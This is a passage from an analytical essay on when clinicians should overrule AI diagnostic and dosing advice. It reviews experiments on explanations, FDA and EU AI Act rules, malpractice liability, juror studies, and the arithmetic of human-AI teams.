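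Clinicians in that experiment departed from the AI's advice more when it came without an explanation. Since the AI alone did better than any of the teams, departing from it less was probably better on average. But an explanation that makes people depart less from a good model raises $F$ even if it doesn't help them find the cases where the model is wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging recent result concerns written explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them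 to work alone or to see advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

The plain format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A second group saw the five likeliest diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, and a third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to GPT-4's diagnosis, or to the first on the list of five. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases in which the accompanying explanation was correct and the second for cases in which it was not:

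| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a language model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list followed most of GPT-4's mistakes, while those who saw the reasoning rejected about 70% of them. Radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis rejected a similar share, between 69% and 75%. Compared with a single diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to follow right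 advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

Another result casts doubt on whether the radiologists were checking the reasoning. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty steps, 94.0% followed it, slightly more than when the steps were correct. Some had surely made the diagnosis on their own, but those who had found the steps wrong might still have been expected to hesitate, and there is no sign that they did.

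The 12.2 points also combine the effect of the explanations with that of more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Compared with the plain format, the gain was 7.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2. A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained 5 points from the higher accuracy alone. Spitzer and colleagues defend this design as realistic, since a hospital that changes the format will also change the accuracy. That defence is fair for deciding which format to buy, but less so for deciding whether explanations help people judge advice.

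They tried to separate the two in several ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the others. When they adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, its lead over the plain format was no longer significant. They also looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. Radiologists got 77.6% of these right without AI, 89.6% with the plain format, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect on these cases.

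The matched cases probably included little or no wrong advice, since people who followed most of GPT-4's mistakes could hardly have scored 95.8% otherwise. These cases are therefore a poor test of whether reasoning helps people notice errors. The full set is not much better, because each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists and GPT-4 was wrong about just four cases with step-by-step reasoning. If one of those four mistakes was obvious, it would have lowered the 30.4% considerably. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may make errors that are harder to spot.

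### Drug doses

Intensive-care doctors often have to choose a dose without knowing which dose is best. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied 86 intensive-care doctors who prescribed for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases on a computer and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they had no further information, and in others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommendation, or an AI's recommendation with a list of the factors that had influenced it most.

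The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The two shifts were the same for the vasopressor. The explanation gave the advice no extra influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful stayed no closer to the explained advice than those who didn't. Because nobody knew the right dose, the experiment can't show whether the shifts were improvements, and it gives neither $F$ nor $R$.

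The same team then added plainly dangerous advice in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Nineteen intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated ward while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. An experimenter playing the nurse asked each doctor for doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed a safe or an unsafe recommendation with four explanations beside it, including a list of the most important factors and examples from the training data. The doctor could then keep or change the doses.

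The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors used the explanations to work out why unsafe advice was wrong, one would expect a much larger difference. However, Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a real difference because they studied only 19 doctors.

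The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. Their final fluid doses were about as close to the unsafe recommendations as to the safe ones. These distances depend partly on how extreme each recommendation was, so they don't show how often the doctors rejected recommendations. Every doctor saw all four explanations every time, so the study can't show what they would have done without an explanation.

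These doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, while the doctors in the earlier study rated theirs only about 2 out of 5. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely she followed the explained advice in the earlier study, or how much she looked at the explanation in the later one.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked what happens when the explanation itself is wrong. Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with a network's suggested dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared each choice with the dose that three specialists recommended:

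| | Alone | Suggested dose | Suggested dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did better with explained advice than with no advice, but the gain in accuracy over the plain suggestion was not statistically significant. Confidence rose at each step, including among the senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from assessing the same patients a third time, because the clinicians always saw the explanation last.

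In ten further cases, He and colleagues kept the suggested dose but scrambled the explanation, so that it linked findings to the wrong effects. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. This shows that clinicians read the explanations, which the heat-map studies leave in doubt. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. A clinician who kept the right dose but reasonably felt less sure of it after reading a nonsensical explanation would have lost points. The score therefore doesn't show how often the scrambled explanations led clinicians to the wrong dose.

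Good explanations may also hide the network's errors. After specialists reviewed earlier versions, the researchers built medical rules into the method so that its output would agree with what doctors know. The share of the specialists' most important factors that appeared among the top ten items rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. This makes the explanations easier to accept, but if the network relied on something medically absurd, the method might leave it out. The clinician would then miss the clue that should have made her overrule the advice.

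### How consistent the findings are

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affect performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. The reviewers count the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues among the six that found no effect.

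The results for wrong advice are just as mixed. In three studies, explanations lowered performance more when the AI was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept bad recommendations. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less once it had explained a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to raise trust and aim for "appropriate trust", which rises and falls with the quality of the advice. Researchers have rarely measured this. Of the 45 studies in their review, only five recorded clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, 12 used simulated AI, and just two took place in real clinical settings.

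Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images and reached a sunnier set of totals, with one exception. Counting only studies that measured each outcome directly, they found:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more or felt more confident | 33 | 24 |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 20 |
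| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Explanations protected against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The last row matters most for overruling, but it is based on very few studies. In one of the negative studies, 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. The two positive studies, with 16 and 10 clinicians, came from the same research group.

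The 23 positive results for decisions also need discounting. Ud Din and colleagues include studies that compare explained AI with no AI, as well as studies that compare it with unexplained AI. A study can therefore count in favour of explanations even if the prediction caused the improvement. For instance, they list the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of it came before the surgeons saw an explanation. More than half of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate 60% of them as at high risk of bias. They also point out a gap between what clinicians say about explanations and how explanations affect their decisions.

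Some kinds of explanation look more promising than heat maps. One of the two positive studies showed clinicians similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other showed them the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In studies of prostate scans, one group of radiologists rated heat maps poorly, and another found lesions no more accurately with them. A third group did better with explanations based on clinical features. Each group had only seven to ten radiologists, so this finding needs further research.

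The study the review calls its most rigorous found that altered images, which show what would have changed the network's answer, were clearly better than heat maps for understanding and satisfaction. But its 118 participants were not medical experts, so the study doesn't show whether a radiologist would catch more errors with altered images.

### Why the results differ

An explanation can help a clinician reject wrong advice only if she can compare it with something she knows. If GPT-4's explanation for classifying a tumour as malignant is that it has invaded a nearby blood vessel, a radiologist can look at the vessel. A patch of colour over the tumour gives her nothing as definite to check. This may be why explanations based on clinical features did better with prostate scans, and it fits what Jin and colleagues concluded about their heat maps.

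Doctors can also go wrong when they check an explanation against medical knowledge. Several intensive-care doctors told Nagendran and colleagues that the factors listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. They may have been right to be suspicious. But researchers hope that AI will find patterns doctors have missed, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern would look implausible at first. Doctors who reject advice whenever its explanation looks strange will sometimes reject the advice they could have learned the most from.

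The explanation must also reveal the particular error. In the pneumonia case, a faithful heat map wouldn't show that the system had mistaken fluid for infection, because the map marks both in the same way. A list of the findings the system used would help if nobody had entered the patient's swollen ankles. Arguments for and against the diagnosis might help even more, because they would present heart failure as a rival explanation and the clinician would have to consider why the system's output was infection instead.

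Clinicians can, however, follow a wrong prediction even when its explanation reveals the error. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the heat maps pointed to the wrong parts of the X-ray, and the clinicians followed the biased predictions anyway. A written warning that the prediction depended on the patient's bones might have worked better, but a program that could write such a warning could probably have corrected the prediction.

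Expertise affects both rates. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Experts also tend to trust AI less, so they can miss out on advice that would have improved their decisions. In one study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was unsure of its answer, probably because experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. Junior clinicians have more to gain from a correct explanation but are less able to spot a wrong one, as He and colleagues saw with insulin. This pattern doesn't always hold, since general radiologists and specialists in the radiology experiment both tended to do best with step-by-step reasoning.

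Checking also takes time. Doctors in the first intensive-care study averaged 79 seconds per case when the recommendation came without an explanation and 83 seconds when it came with one. In four extra seconds, a doctor could glance at a list of factors but could hardly test them against the patient's record. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and their step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which would take most people more than half a minute to read. A radiologist might read one that long for a difficult scan, but is unlikely to do so for every patient on a busy shift.

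Time pressure can make relying on AI look like a success. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which a time limit made clinicians' own diagnoses worse, but with AI advice they did as well as colleagues who had no limit, by relying on the AI more. That works well as long as the AI is right, but clinicians who rely on it because they are short of time are also the least likely to read an explanation of why it might be wrong.

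An explanation can persuade clinicians without informing them. In a small study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Well-written text may be especially persuasive, since people are used to judging colleagues partly by how well they argue. GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses led radiologists to follow far more mistakes than its step-by-step reasoning did, although the two were about the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that readers take the five diagnoses for a complete set and stop considering others.

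They add that lists may suit more accurate models, because a radiologist who usually follows the first item will then usually be right. The formula for her accuracy supports this. If the model is right 99% of the time, rejecting all its mistakes instead of none would improve her accuracy by only one percentage point, and she could easily lose more than that by rejecting right answers. But she would see a mistake only once in a hundred cases, so she would get little practice in recognising mistakes and have little reason to read the explanations.

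## What the law requires, and who is liable for following or overruling

Whether or not explanations improve doctors' decisions, regulators can require companies to provide them, and a court can ask a doctor to justify how she used a machine's advice. American law makes it easier to sell software whose advice a clinician can check, while European law concentrates on the clinician's power to reject the advice. If a patient is harmed, the clinician may be held liable for following the advice or for overruling it.

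### The American exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients. A law of December 2016 exempts some of this software. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on how the agency reads that law, a program is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

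- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can come from the patient's record or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

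The software in the pneumonia case can't be exempt, whatever explanation it comes with, because it analyses an X-ray. The American rule closest to a demand for explanation therefore doesn't apply to image networks, even though they did much to prompt that demand. It matters mainly for software that works from notes, diagnoses and single test results.

To meet the criterion about reviewing the basis, the FDA recommends that developers tell the clinician:

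- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which data it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they must be
- in plain language, how it generally works, what data the developers relied on, and how it did in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely
- the relevant facts about this patient and anything the software doesn't know, such as missing or corrupted data

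The FDA expects this even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret. It also warns against giving clinicians too much information at once. Developers may use a different approach if it lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation equally well.

Much of the list concerns testing, which London would approve of, but the FDA's examples go further. In one, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and the clinician has plenty of time to think. The program still fails because she can't find out what information it took from the record, whether its results apply to her patients, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Another program suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how many steps they walk a day. It passes because it shows how the patient compares with similar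 people and which days have no step count.

The FDA wants to know what influenced the recommendation as well as which data went in, but its guidance sets no test of whether the stated influences are the real ones. In the Australian intensive-care study, two methods listed different main factors for the same warning. A developer could perhaps satisfy the FDA with either list.

The guidance has also become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 version seemed to require a list of options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA still thinks the law exempts only software that offers options, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if just one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms,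 recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Covington says the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide when only one option is appropriate. There was little reason to think that lists were safer, since radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses followed most of its mistakes.

Software that advises on urgent decisions is still not exempt. In 2022 the FDA excluded it because the agency did not regard time-critical advice as a mere recommendation. The FDA now excludes it because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and because people rely on machines more when they are in a hurry. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt, as can a warning about two drugs that interact badly. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is regulated as a device, and so is a sepsis alarm.

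Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, which the FDA can regulate, and the company may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. Babic and colleagues noted that most AI devices passed FDA review by a route that usually involves no clinical trial. An opaque network can therefore reach American hospitals legally, and its developers don't have to show that a doctor can retrace how it reached its output.

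Medical chatbots for clinicians are harder to classify, and Covington notes that the FDA does not directly address them. If the FDA accepted a language model's own account of its reasons, a developer could meet the criterion with a merely plausible explanation.

### European oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places more emphasis on the person using the software. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The final text keeps that phrase from the draft but omits the European Parliament's proposed exception for cases in which interfering would make the results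 worse. Article 14 doesn't require clinicians to prove that their judgement is better than the system's advice before they reject it.

Under the Article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. This is an odd duty to place on a designer, because a company can display a warning but can't make a tired doctor heed it. The experiments on explanations give little reason to expect that showing her an explanation of the system's output would help much.

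Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also cover any technical features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable". This wording could allow a network that comes with good test results but no explanation of individual decisions. Other articles require automatic logs, which would help someone replay a decision but not necessarily understand it.

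Hospitals also have a duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital required a nurse like Melissa Beebe to get a physician's approval before overriding an alert, it would have to either assign the oversight to the physician or give the nurse more authority.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. Manufacturers had wanted to follow only the existing device rules. MedTech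 Europe, the industry's trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption but medical devices did not.

Much of the software in use may still be exempt from the new rules in 2028. A company that has already sold one unit of a model in the EU by then can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and these may include systems used in many public hospitals.

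The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own rules already give equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, which can apply to Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 is more likely to be limited, because device law already requires instructions for use but has nothing as explicit as Article 14's power to override an output. The Commission can't use this mechanism to relax the hospital's duties under Article 26.

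A separate reform of the device rules could change much more. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of regulated products. Most of the Act, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, doesn't apply directly to products in that part. Device law would become the main framework and could take over some of the Act's requirements, but it is unclear how much clinicians' power to overrule AI would then depend on AI-specific rules.

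The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members carry out such checks, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them, though the warning may still be right. The reform is not yet law, and August 2028 remains the date for now.

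### What patients can demand

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it probably doesn't help the woman with pneumonia. Under it, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. However, the right covers only systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and medical devices are usually classed as high-risk because they are regulated products instead.

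The Annex III list also includes some medical software, such as systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. If a program made the woman wait three hours because it rated her as less urgent, she could have a right to an explanation. If the same hospital's software then misdiagnosed her, she would have no such right under Article 86. This difference is hard to justify from her point of view, because the wrong diagnosis could harm her just as much.

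Data protection law gives a stronger right in fewer cases. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

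That is close to asking a network what it would have concluded if the patient's temperature had been normal. The information also has to be somewhat faithful, because it has to describe what the company actually did. But the rules on automated decisions mainly cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they don't apply when a doctor examines the patient and makes up her own mind. They might apply if she approved whatever the screen displayed. In an earlier case about credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it.

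For the pneumonia software, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it mainly demands | Does it apply to the pneumonia software? |
|---|---|---|
| American exemption | Grounds that a clinician can review | No, because the software analyses an X-ray |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The power to overrule, and enough information to interpret the output | From August 2028, unless it is an older model or the law changes |
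| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the patient of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not, unless it also decides how urgently to see her |
| Data protection law | The procedure and principles actually applied to the patient's data | Only if the doctor's part is little more than a formality |

Data protection law comes closest to requiring what Holzinger and colleagues asked for in 2017, but mainly for decisions in which no clinician has a real say. When a doctor takes part, the law tends to rely on her judgement and to require less information about the machine's output. This makes sense only if she can tell when the machine is wrong.

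### Blame for following and for overruling

A doctor is usually liable for malpractice if she failed to give competent care and the failure injured the patient. In the pneumonia case, she could be at fault for following the machine if she gave fluid to a patient with obvious signs of heart failure. She could also be at fault for overruling it if the patient did have pneumonia and she withheld antibiotics without a good reason. The court asks what a competent doctor would have done with what she knew at the time, so she is not automatically liable because her decision turned out to be wrong or the machine's turned out to be right.

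The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who follow an AI's advice should be ready to give an evidence-based reason for the treatment, and that those who depart from it should record why. These are recommendations, but they imply that neither the AI's advice nor a doctor's intuition would be a good defence on its own.

English courts also look for reasons. A doctor can defend herself by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Since the 1997 case Bolitho, a judge has been able to reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. This defence depends on whether the treatment was reasonable, so an expert witness can support it even if the doctor has poor insight into what drove her decision. The pathologist's checkable findings would help such a court, but a list of the exact weights he gave them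 would add little.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) conclude in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that, under American law, a doctor who gives standard treatment is generally not liable, even if she rejects unusual AI advice that would have been better for the patient. If she follows unusual advice and it harms the patient, she may be liable. Doctors therefore have an incentive to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could change if following a well-tested system became part of standard care, because a doctor would then need a good reason to overrule it.

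Whether the doctor follows the system or overrules it, the records will often contain evidence against her. In the example from Herrmann and colleagues, the doctor disagrees with a more accurate system about 185 patients in every 1,000. If she always overruled it, she would be wrong about roughly 142 of those patients, and each record would show that the system had been right. If she always followed it, she would be wrong about only 43, but her own notes might contain the findings that should have led her to overrule it. Few of these mistakes would lead to a lawsuit, but a court would never see the cases in which she overruled the system and saved the patient.

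### How jurors might see it

In the United States, juries of ordinary people often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to each judge one of four stories in which a patient came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or unusual treatment. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not reduce their criticism in the same way. Participants apparently gave doctors some credit for following the AI's advice as well as for following normal practice. If real jurors think the same way, accepting unusual advice is less risky than Price and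 colleagues suggest.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, studied missed diagnoses. They had 1,334 adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, and others that an AI had also missed the problem or had correctly flagged it. Some also learned how often the AI made the relevant kind of mistake. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

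| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with its rate of missed disease | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with its rate of false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overruling a correct flag, while agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave little protection from blame. In the brain bleed case, all of the extra blame disappeared when participants learned how often the AI raised false alarms. They could then see why a sensible radiologist might have dismissed the flag. The error rates made less difference in the lung cancer case, and those differences could be due to chance.

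Information about the AI's track record helped the radiologist, without any explanation of how the AI had reached its answer about that scan. This supports the case for tested accuracy, since a hospital that keeps good records of false alarms is also collecting evidence for its doctors' defence. Such records may not help a doctor who overrules a very accurate system, because a low rate of false alarms would make the decision look more careless.

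These experiments can't predict verdicts, because the participants read short summaries alone, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors. Every story also ended badly, so the results don't show how people would judge a doctor whose decision to overrule the AI had been good. But doctors may respond to the risk of liability long before courts settle the question. A radiologist who fears having to explain why she dismissed an AI's flag could order another scan to protect herself, and many patients would then have tests they didn't need.

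### Developers, hospitals and the courts

Courts have so far said little about doctors who follow or overrule AI. The closest American decisions involve ordinary software or insurance. In 2022 a federal appeals court revived a claim against Cerner, which makes hospital record systems, over the design of a screen for ordering oxygen monitoring. The case suggests that a company can face a trial over confusing software even if a clinician was using it.

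In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth to continue. The plaintiffs say that it used an algorithm instead of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care, which the company denies. The surviving claims rest on documents in which the insurer said that clinical staff or physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case depends partly on whether they did. A hospital that promises patients a doctor's judgement could face a similar argument if its doctors routinely approve the machine's output, though a malpractice claim against it would involve different law.

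Rules meant to keep doctors in control may also help companies escape blame. An American developer can avoid device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis of its advice. If a patient sues, the developer can argue that the clinician was supposed to check the advice herself, even if she had no time to read the information on her screen.

European law is becoming tougher on manufacturers. A directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and lets patients claim for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one, provided the patient shows that a defect is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. An opaque system could therefore put the company that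 sells it at a legal disadvantage.

The directive doesn't cover whether the doctor was at fault, which remains a matter for national law. The Commission had proposed common rules to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. A patient whose doctor followed wrong advice from an AI system may therefore have one claim against the manufacturer for a defective product and another against the doctor or hospital for careless treatment. If the doctor overruled correct advice, there may be no defect, in which case the patient can sue only the doctor or hospital.

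## How overruling should be organised in clinical practice

Clinicians usually have the legal power to reject a machine's advice, and they may be held responsible if they use that power badly. A hospital still has to decide when it wants them to overrule the machine and how it will check whether they do so well. A doctor who overrules a good machine too often will harm patients, even if each of her objections sounds reasonable.

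### When overruling pays

Suppose a machine diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients correctly. A doctor rejects a tenth of its correct diagnoses, which loses nine. She also rejects half of its ten wrong ones, and her own diagnosis is right for 60% of those five patients, which gains three. The final diagnosis is then right for 84 patients, six fewer than if she had accepted all of the machine's answers.

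In general, let $a$ again be the machine's accuracy and $R$ the share of its wrong answers that the doctor rejects. She also rejects a share $q$ of its right answers, and when she rejects a wrong one, her own is right in a share $c$ of cases. Her overruling then changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)Rc - aq$$

With only two possible diagnoses, $c$ is 1. Overruling pays if the result is positive, which means that

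$$q < Rc\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The doctor in the example corrects 30% of the machine's mistakes ($Rc = 0.5 \times 0.6$). If that stays the same while the machine improves, she has to become much more careful about its right answers:

| Machine's accuracy | Largest share of right answers she can reject before overruling does net harm |
|---|---|
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

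The share of AI mistakes that doctors catch may change as the machines improve. It will rise if the machines make fewer subtle mistakes but still make absurd ones, and fall if only subtle mistakes remain.

The formula also counts every error equally, though some are far worse than others. In the first example, overruling would still do more good than harm if the mistakes the doctor corrected were, on average, more than three times as serious as the ones she introduced. She can often avoid choosing between her judgement and the machine's by checking further. In the pneumonia case, she could order the blood test for strain on the heart before deciding whether to overrule the machine, and little would be lost if the machine turned out to be right.

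These are averages over all her patients, and she doesn't have to overrule at the same rate for all of them. Most ways of organising overruling are meant to direct her attention to the patients for whom the machine is least reliable.

### How doctors and machines do together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did clearly better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

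Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. In one set of experiments they describe, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached only 69%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

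Those experiments predate today's language models and often used students or online workers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 American physicians on cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had asked specialists. Each physician wrote plans for six patients, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated how much good or harm each possible action would do.

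Physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Some barely used the AI, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges with it. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4's responses often included an appropriate step that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model.

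These omissions should not all count as bad overrules. The scoring rewards complete plans and ignores cost, and it often treats a step as missing if the physician implied it without writing it down. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may not think belong in the answer. Even allowing for all this, the physicians left a lot of good advice unused.

Other recent studies find that AI helps doctors, but do not show that doctors improve on the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but a clinician and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based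 Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading AI suggestions, which raised their adherence to guidelines to 70% and led to very few harmful changes. One sensibly refused to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it.

These studies are all experiments, but Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed what radiologists did in ordinary practice after an American health system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

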